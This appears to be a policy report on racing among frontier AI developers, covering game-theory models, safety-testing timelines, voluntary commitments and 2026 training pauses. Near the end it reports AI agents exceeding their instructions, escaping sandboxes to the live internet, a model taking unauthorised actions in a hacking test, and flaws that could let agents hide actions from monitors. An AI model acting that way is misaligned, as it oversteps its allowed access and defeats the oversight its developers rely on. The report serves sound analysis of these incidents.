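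In a worked case with a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer restraint. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going. If safety knowledge advanced at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain.

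Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay between building a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. At low hazard, restraint still fails. At intermediate hazard, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough, because a firm that cheats can use the delay to build a lead that its rival never closes. With g = 0.5, a firm that races unseen for six months gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed development. At high hazard, restraint can last however long the delay is. Whatever the delay, both firms racing also remains a possible outcome, so openness does not guarantee restraint.

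Information seems to increase danger in the 2013 model and reduce it in this one, but the two models involve different kinds of information. Armstrong and his colleagues let teams choose their safety level only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by taking more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can match a rival's restraint or speed. Telling rivals how far a company has got may therefore have the opposite effect from letting them verify that it has slowed down.

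### How much a common rule might slow development

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much faster developers go when they race. The model follows three developers from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys what all three have at stake.

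Delay has a benefit and a cost in this model. Safety knowledge grows over time and reduces the danger at every later stage, but a slower developer also spends more months exposed to the danger at each stage. A developer accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces total hazard by enough. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, a reduction of 0.25% is sufficient, because that is the monthly rate at which the companies discount later profits. A racing developer requires 8.3%, which is 33 times as much. The formula is

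required reduction = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers (3), r is the discount rate (0.25% a month), κ is the strength of the contest (7.5% a month) and π is the prize's share of the companies' total value (a half).

The first term is 0.75%. A developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, since its rivals bear the rest, so it demands three times the reduction that the group would. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The second term, 7.5%, is the contest effect. A developer with a month's head start gains some of its rivals' chances of winning, whereas under a common rule all developers arrive together, so their chances don't change. A developer one year ahead of two equal rivals would win 55% of the time instead of a third.

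| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on the order in which the model makes its changes. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If the model first makes each developer count all the hazard from its own research, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average of the two is 65%. The effects multiply each other, because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives three times the weight to anything it gains from speed.

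The best common rule nearly stops capability research for years. If the delay is limited to a year, the chance of a catastrophe is still nearly 50%.

Restraint by one developer achieves much less than the common rule. Each of the three developers contributes a third of the hazard, so if one removed almost all of its share while the others carried on unchanged, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 61%. In Gan's model, however, the rivals respond by reducing their research share from 50% to 35%. The probability then falls to 57%, which achieves 27% of the common rule's improvement.

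Even that modest response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were small enough compared with the rest of the companies' value, rivals would react to a little restraint by speeding up.

Extra safety work also reduces the risk less than one might expect, because developers offset part of it by going faster. If every developer had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the racing developers would put the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1% with the same safety share and 5.8% with the original 5% share, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the limit on speed.

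Gan applies this result to the White House Accord. The Accord's audits could lead companies to do more safety work, but it does not limit speed. But the Accord doesn't require a 25% safety share, and the model does not measure how well audits work. A developer that used 75% of its compute for research and 25% for safety would have none left for customers. Developers in Gan's model can do this because their payoffs don't include revenue during the period. Real companies need that revenue and would probably speed up less, so compulsory safety work might reduce the risk more than the model suggests.

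### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

The 18 months is an input taken from a worked example by forecasters in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, as are the three companies and the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. The forecasters also judge that strict government limits on each company's risk would cut that probability to 40%. Gan uses the 40% figure to set how quickly safety research reduces danger.

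Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that the model produces this share. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether the real contest is that strong. The model's results, the 69 months and the 6% risk, depend on these inputs.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, racing is still more dangerous than the common rule, but the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest then accounts for less than half of that gap on average.

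The contest strength cannot be fitted to make a 50% research share an equilibrium if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8%. Developers still race in both cases, because when the danger is that low, discounting and the hazard externality push them past 50% without any contest. With a 9-month or 12-month period and the original contest strength, they go to the maximum of 95%. The 11.8% limit matters because AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 5% to 10% in surveys that Gan cites, although an estimate for a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

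A more basic assumption is that safety knowledge grows over time. If it didn't, delay would only prolong the exposure, and developers would not slow down either in a race or under the common rule. Anyone who doubts that extra months would produce useful safety research should therefore also doubt the rule's benefit. The model covers only domestic developers, so it can't show what a rule would achieve if foreign rivals stayed outside it.

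### Whether people and markets behave this way

All of these models assume calculating players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved in a simple race. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

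The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice when their opponent had made one in the round before. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically weaker and depended on what the players had just done.

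This tentatively supports the idea that one competitor's haste spreads to another, because the researchers turned to these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people treat a danger they share with their rivals. In addition, the participants were not running companies.

Competition can also encourage spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. If a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations, for instance, the agency loses money and reputation, and its competitors benefit. Competition therefore generally leads such businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider, however, may spend too little because it does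 not receive the full value of a safer model.

Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The two-developer example fits catastrophic risks better, because the accident also hurts the careful company and leaves customers no safer rival to turn to. The fifth premise, that nothing offsets the gain from hurrying, looks weak for everyday failures that customers notice, but more plausible for rare, severe harms that no customer has yet experienced.

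### Racing to release and racing to develop

A company in the AI race can hurry in two ways. In a race to release, it spends less time on testing and safeguards between finishing a model and launching it, in order to win customers. In a race to develop, it puts more computing power into building the next model or starts training before its security is ready. A company can do one without the other. For example, it can hold back a launch while its own researchers use the model, and the computing power it saves by not serving customers could even speed up its research.

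The two-developer example concerns release, but most of the formal models concern development and are of little help in predicting whether companies skip tests before a launch. Gan's common rule limits research, and in *Racing to Ruin* the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it. The AI Futures Project likewise defines pacing by when developers build AI models above a given ability. Evidence that a company hurried or delayed a launch therefore neither confirms nor refutes these formal models.

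*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) is an exception because it models the release decision. The simulated developer can give a new model to defenders of computer systems before attackers get it. Equal access helps attackers more, because defenders have to build and test a repair while attackers only have to exploit the flaw. A head start for defenders therefore gives protection. Early access for defenders was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of the simulated cases, although language models estimated the inputs. A staggered release can reduce harm without slowing development.

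A duty to publish a safety plan mainly affects the race to release, because a plan can commit a company to tests and safeguards before a launch. California's fine for skipping them is tiny compared with the prize in the example, so it would do little in a prisoner's dilemma. Publication could help more in a stag hunt, because each developer could see that its rivals had committed to similar tests. Vague or easily rewritten plans would not reassure developers much.

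The same duty has less effect on the race to develop. A plan limits development only if it includes a condition for halting development. It also doesn't show rivals how far a company's internal models have advanced. California's summaries of internal risks go to a state office, and its transparency reports are due only at release, so neither shortens the delay that makes restraint fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten that delay by tracking internal research. Gan finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, but a safety plan does not contain those findings.

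Better information about rivals could still change what companies do under their existing plans. For example, Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model does not apply in a close race where the evidence about competitors' safeguards is unclear. If developers had to disclose more about their internal models and safeguards, that evidence might become clear enough for the promise to apply.

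## How to judge whether competition has cut safety testing short

This kind of disclosure matters most if companies cut their tests to keep up with one another. Showing that they do requires evidence that a developer tested a model less than it had planned, or less than the model's abilities warranted, and that it did so because of a rival. Most of the public evidence is about the testing and offers little insight into the reason. Much of it concerns when a company published its results, which may not reflect how long it tested.

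### What outsiders can measure

1. Days from the finished model to its release. This is the most direct measure, but companies rarely publish it. The starting point is also vague, because developers alternate between refining a model and testing it. A company that had tested every intermediate version might need only a few days at the end.
2. Days given to outside testers. The EU's Code of Practice recommends at least 20 business days, which makes a useful benchmark. The number doesn't show whether the testers had the final version or whether the company could still act on what they found.
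3. Days from release to the system card. Anyone can count these, but a company can test properly and publish late, or test badly and publish on time.
4. Missing reports. A missing report shows that the company told the public nothing, though it may still have run tests.
5. How closely rivals' launches cluster. Launches in the same week suggest that companies are watching each other, but they reveal nothing about the tests.

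Launches also cluster by chance. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each of which launches a model every 60 days without regard to the others. Each rival has a 25% chance of launching within a week of the developer's own launch, since that window covers 15 days out of 60. The chance that at least one of the four launches in that window is 68%.

Even when several companies release models within days of each other, the cause may be something other than competition. xAI, now SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day, and Meta introduced Muse Spark 1.1 the same week, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. But OpenAI had been waiting for the government's permission, which came on 8 July, so its launch date depended largely on officials. In early September,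 OpenAI and Anthropic also made announcements in the same week. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and a company preparing to do that wants good news whatever its rivals are doing.

### Cases from 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The Washington Post reported that July that safety staff had squeezed their tests into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. If the Post was right, the launch date determined how long testing lasted, but that alone doesn't show that OpenAI chose the date because of a rival. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's alignment work, left the company in the month of the release. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports his complaint that safety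 had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

In April 2025 the Financial Times made the broader claim that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (summarised in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and quotes a tester who called this "reckless". The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and reported that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

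The accounts of eight sources are the best evidence that testing time fell at a leading developer. Eight is a good number, but the sources were anonymous, and the only point of comparison is GPT-4, which may have been unusual. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the updated Preparedness Framework.

Google was late to report safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made the model available to anyone for free on 25 March 2025 without publishing any. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. OpenAI's safety report for its Deep Research tool had also come out weeks late that year (Fortune, 2025).

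Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or might have finished testing and adopted a policy of withholding results until general release. The delay is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show which one is correct. Google has also said that it gave the UK AI Security Institute access only after the release, which is more direct evidence because it concerns the testing itself. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, Fortune (2025) reported.

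xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and there was still none on 17 July, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The company did publish one later.

A developer can also run a test, publish the result and release the model anyway. In August 2025 xAI adopted its rule against deploying a model that lies more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. None of the five measures would have detected this, because xAI ran the test and disclosed the score.

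### Cases from 2026

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard reasoning problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. Gallagher's group, the Midas Project, asked whether Google had published any new evaluations. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests before the launch.

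A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think was already running on the new model, so people used it for seven days before Google published the results. The jump in the score makes this plausible, but Google gave a different account. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is dated only "February 2026", so readers can't calculate the lag in days from the card alone.

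Grok 4.5 is a clearer case. It launched without a model card, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch. The card includes results on hacking, biology and resistance to jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards), but its stated primary purpose is to describe what the model can do. The previous card, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) from April, began with malicious use and loss of control.

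The July card doesn't give the dates of xAI's safety tests. One chart compares Grok 4.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public the day after Grok 4.5's launch. Unless xAI had early access, it must have run that comparison after launching its own model. The chart measures skill at AI research, though, so the safety tests could have come earlier.

In August the trade site Forkast reported that Grok 4.6 had also come out without a card. SpaceXAI has since published one.

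The table collects five of these releases. An empty cell means that no figure is public.

| Release | Date | Time for testing | First safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | About a week, according to press reports | August 2024, about 12 weeks later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | | About three weeks later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | | None by 17 July; published later |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | 12 February 2026 | | A week later, if it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
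| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | | Six days later |

The only testing time in the table comes from a newspaper's sources. Public debate has focused on late reports mainly because anyone can see when they were published.

### Whether reports became more punctual after SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report by the day they release a new model. National Law Review says this includes substantially modified models. The Midas Project argued that xAI may have broken this rule with Grok 4.5. That depends partly on whether the model passed the law's compute threshold, which xAI hasn't disclosed.

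To find out whether the law made safety reports more punctual, one would list every release by the same developers in 2025 and 2026 and count the days from when customers could first use each model to its first safety report. Nobody appears to have published such a count. In the known cases, the lags got shorter. Google's fell from about three weeks to at most one. xAI took six days to publish a report on Grok 4.5, whereas a year earlier it still hadn't published one on Grok 4 after roughly the same time. But these cases attracted attention because the reports were late, so we can't tell from them how punctual reports typically were in either year.

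A full count would still leave the cause uncertain, because the EU was introducing its rules in the same period. Models below California's compute threshold would make a good comparison group. If reports on the larger models became more punctual and reports on the smaller ones did not, California's law would be a likely reason. But outsiders can't tell which models fall below the threshold while developers keep their compute totals secret. The 2026 cases do show that a legal deadline has not ended late reporting.

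### Other reasons for short testing

Automated tests run faster than manual ones, so a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing. Suppose a model has one serious flaw, which testers take ten days on average to find, with the same chance of finding it each hour until they do. They would find it 26% of the time within three days and 95% of the time within thirty. If automation made them ten times faster, they would find it 95% of the time within three days.

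One would compare the lists of tests from before and after a company's testing time shrank to judge whether automation or haste explains the change. Automation should leave slow tests that rely on people in place. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped people acquire biological weapons and had outside experts attack the model. If tests like these disappeared from a company's reports as its testing time shrank, faster software would not explain the change. The Financial Times' claim that OpenAI's tests had fewer resources and became less thorough is also hard to explain by automation alone.

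Good testers can find a flaw quickly, but it takes much longer to become confident that no others remain. Before GPT-5.6's public release, the UK AI Security Institute took only hours to find jailbreaks that worked across a wide range of hacking requests, and OpenAI says it addressed them before launch, according to the Center for AI Safety.

Successive models also resemble each other, so a developer may reasonably rely on its tests of the previous one. If this explains short testing, testing should take a few days for a minor update and much longer for a large jump in ability. A developer could also repeat a sample of the old tests and publish how closely the results match. Google's first answer about Deep Think relied on this kind of resemblance, but the rise from 31.1% to 84.6% is a good reason to doubt it.

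A staged release can shorten testing before launch because some testing happens after launch, with a small group of users. GPT-5.6 went to selected partners about two weeks before the public got it. How many people have early access matters, as does whether the company would still delay or change the model because of what they find. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, but anyone could use it, so the label did little to limit the risk.

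If competition is cutting testing short, testing time should change in response to what rivals do. The most convincing evidence would be an internal schedule showing that managers moved the planned end of testing to an earlier date after a rival announced a launch. None of the public cases includes such a document, and SB 53 doesn't require transparency reports to contain one. The next best method is to compare similar models from the same company, some launched just after a rival's model and others at times without rival launches. If the company ran fewer of its slow tests on the first group, automation and resemblance would not explain the difference well.

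Comparisons between companies are less useful. In mid-2025, Anthropic reported more than ten tests on biological and chemical weapons for Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek reported none for its R1 model, according to the Future of Life Institute. Both companies faced strong competition, so other factors, such as management's priorities and what each government expects, must explain much of the difference. Even a company with no rivals might hurry because it needs revenue.

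### What insiders and experts can add

Insiders can describe a company's motives, which dates alone can't show. Their testimony is most valuable when a named person describes a specific decision at their own company, especially if the company would not want it known.

Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could have forced Anthropic to pause while rivals carried on. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. His account is therefore good evidence that the company was under pressure, but not that it made a bad decision. It also suggests that competition could distort how a company interprets its tests even if it doesn't shorten them.

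A company can lose business by showing restraint. After Anthropic refused some military uses of its models on safety grounds, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But that dispute was about permitted uses, not testing time.

The open letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", shows how widely people in the industry worry about competition. Employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. Willison (2026) summarises their concern as intense competitive pressure combined with faster progress. The letter had 1,324 signatures within days. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day,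 when it included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories left public comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", although he did not think progress was dangerously fast yet. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought the companies were "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Both are named employees describing their own industry, but neither identifies a test that a company shortened. The signatories chose to sign, so we can't tell from their number what share of employees agree. The letter is also about the race to develop AI rather than the race to release it.

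Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) on 6 September, three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He called for mandatory safety standards and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until those standards existed. He also described OpenAI's focus on automating AI research as the only way to stay at the frontier.

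This is strong evidence that the wish to keep up influences what OpenAI builds, because Pachocki is in charge of research there. But he gives no testing times, and he mentions another reason for speed: defenders will need powerful AI to protect against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls that argument circular because it answers the danger of powerful models by building more of them. Even so, a developer might hurry for reasons it considers protective. OpenAI could also benefit from common standards, so a call for them isn't purely an admission against its own interest.

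Axios' report of 24 November draws on more than two dozen sources who knew of internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that Axios did not name these employees. They were worried about what the companies might do with unreleased models, so the report can't establish that anyone had already shortened a test. Both companies replied that they might slow their releases. The number of sources makes it likely that the worry is real and fairly common at both companies.

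Outside experts also take competitive pressure seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", defined as developers or states racing for advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest in the study.

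On average, they put the probability that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk in the study.

Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. The definition also assumes that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so the experts judged how bad the result would be without testing whether racing has that effect. Their answers are a reason to collect better data on testing times, but can't replace that data.

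## How to judge whether voluntary commitments have delayed a release

Companies make voluntary commitments partly to resist the pressure to hurry releases. If the commitments work, some models should have been released later than they otherwise would have been, because a company had promised to test or protect them first. Several studies check whether companies keep their commitments, but they don't cover release dates. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced several pauses and delays, most of which they had not promised in advance.

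### What compliance studies measure

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models or ran a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers didn't count leaks or press reports.

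The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The scores measure how much outsiders could confirm, which may be less than what the companies did, so a score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences against theft. Some signatories also train few models of their own.

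The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they set a deadline of February 2025 for publishing a safety plan. METR counted twelve published plans in December 2025, so unless it missed some, at least eight of the twenty signatories were ten months late.

In China, 17 companies promised in December 2024 to assess their models for safety before making them public. Zhang and colleagues write that one of them, DeepSeek, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results. DeepSeek may well have kept its promise, but outsiders can't confirm that.

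None of these studies shows whether a promise changed a launch date. The most relevant of the 30 indicators is whether a company reported the attacks it used to decide if a model was fit to deploy. A company could earn that point by testing for a week, publishing the results and launching on the day it had planned, while one that quietly postponed a launch for three months would earn nothing for the delay. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, especially whether it changed their actions.

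### What would show that a promise caused a delay

Showing that a commitment delayed a release requires knowing when the company would otherwise have launched. It also requires a promise the company made beforehand and evidence that the promise's condition was met. Usually only the actual launch date is public.

Companies also delay launches for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but late that year Amodei said only that it would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. He gave no safety reason, and the article described delays and disappointing results across the industry.

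Limits on access can have commercial causes too. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had strained its computing capacity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about a safety pause that same week, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

A company can also hold a model back without having promised anything. OpenAI did this in 2019, years before the first safety plans, when it called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. A voluntary decision like this is weak evidence of whether commitments work, because the company remains free to decide differently next time.

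### Two releases in 2025

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run, twice in the summer of 2025. In June Altman put off the launch by about a month, saying the researchers had achieved something unexpected. In July, a week before the new date, he postponed it indefinitely to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He said OpenAI could not recall the weights once they were out, according to Liberal.gr, a Greek news site that relayed TechCrunch's report. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks after the date set in June.

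This is one of the clearest cases of a late release, because both the planned week and the actual date were public. The stated reason is plausible because an open-weight release is irreversible. But OpenAI's head of research on the model also said the company wanted to be proud of it "on all axes", and the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had released a strong open model, Kimi K2, on the day OpenAI announced the delay, so the extra time could have been for quality as well as safety. Altman did not say that a written plan required the extra tests.

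Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a company can remove a promise before the promise causes a delay. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the fourth level of its safety standards by the time a model reached the third. Opus 4 was the first model it released with third-level protections, because tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. By then Anthropic had set ability thresholds for the fourth level but had not published the detailed warning-sign tests that the original promise included. The company told the newsletter Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work (*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*).

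Under the original promise, Anthropic might have had to finish those tests before it launched Opus 4. But it had the third-level protections ready at launch, as its plan required. A company that prepares its safeguards early may never need to postpone a release, so the lack of a delay doesn't prove that a plan had no effect.

### Mythos, February to June 2026

Anthropic's longest announced release delay in 2026 was for Mythos, which it considered exceptionally good at hacking. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to techtrenches.dev, a blog by a software developer who distrusts Anthropic's motives.

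Outsiders could confirm only part of this. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and described it as too dangerous for the public, so from then on outsiders could see that it was not generally available. For the two months before that, there is only Amodei's word. The restriction also failed to keep out an unauthorised group, which gained access on the day of the announcement. Anthropic kept selling other models in the meantime, including Opus 4.7, which was on the market by May.

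In his November essay, Amodei describes giving up revenue or parts of Anthropic's commercial lead as a choice in line with the company's mission, not as an obligation under its plan. Anthropic began holding Mythos back in the same month it dropped its general promise to pause. The Mythos case is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost to reduce a danger, but weak evidence that a written promise made it do so.

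### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in the summer of 2026. The first was the intrusion at Hugging Face, which led to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The company announced the pause on 18 August but did not answer when Reuters asked for its start date, according to The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing*.

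The second reason was OpenAI's own safety plan, which led it to pause some work on Astra on 7 August. AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) explains that OpenAI's internal rules required stronger safeguards before that work could resume. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, and that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

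The Astra pause is the best evidence that a written plan has slowed a developer. OpenAI had already published its Critical threshold for hacking. It announced that the model might have reached that threshold, then did roughly what the plan required. But the recent intrusion at Hugging Face gave OpenAI a strong reason to tighten security anyway, so the plan may not have caused the pause.

The plan's effect on the release is even harder to judge. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it paused some of the work. It had not announced an earlier launch date, so outsiders can't tell whether the launch slipped by a month or not at all.

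In September OpenAI paused again. On Friday the 25th it disclosed that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. Hours later it announced that it had halted training of its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

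OpenAI later attributed the pause to a different incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning and OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models. It ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start at about 20 September, so OpenAI seems to have told the public roughly halfway through.

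The company used that time to have AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it restarted training, but it did not announce the restart until 23 October. The day before, METR and another outside evaluator, Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

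The evidence for the September pause therefore comes mostly from OpenAI itself. Its most capable public model was already on sale, and OpenAI did not say that it had postponed a launch. The company might still argue that a promise caused both of its pauses. In a September statement, it said the pause after the Hugging Face intrusion carried out its commitment to slow or stop when it finds an unacceptable risk. But that commitment sets no threshold, and OpenAI would probably have needed to secure its systems after the intrusion even without the commitment.

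### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters.

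*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety rules. If a plan is supposed to make pauses unnecessary, a pause after an incident suggests that the plan had a gap.

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was different because no incident had prompted it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei described the step as proactive. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied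 with our safety and security progress by January".

Anthropic said it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It also said it had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These figures suggest a serious effort, but the number of issues doesn't show how dangerous they were.

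Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Anthropic also announced three limits on finished models:

- It suspended the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).
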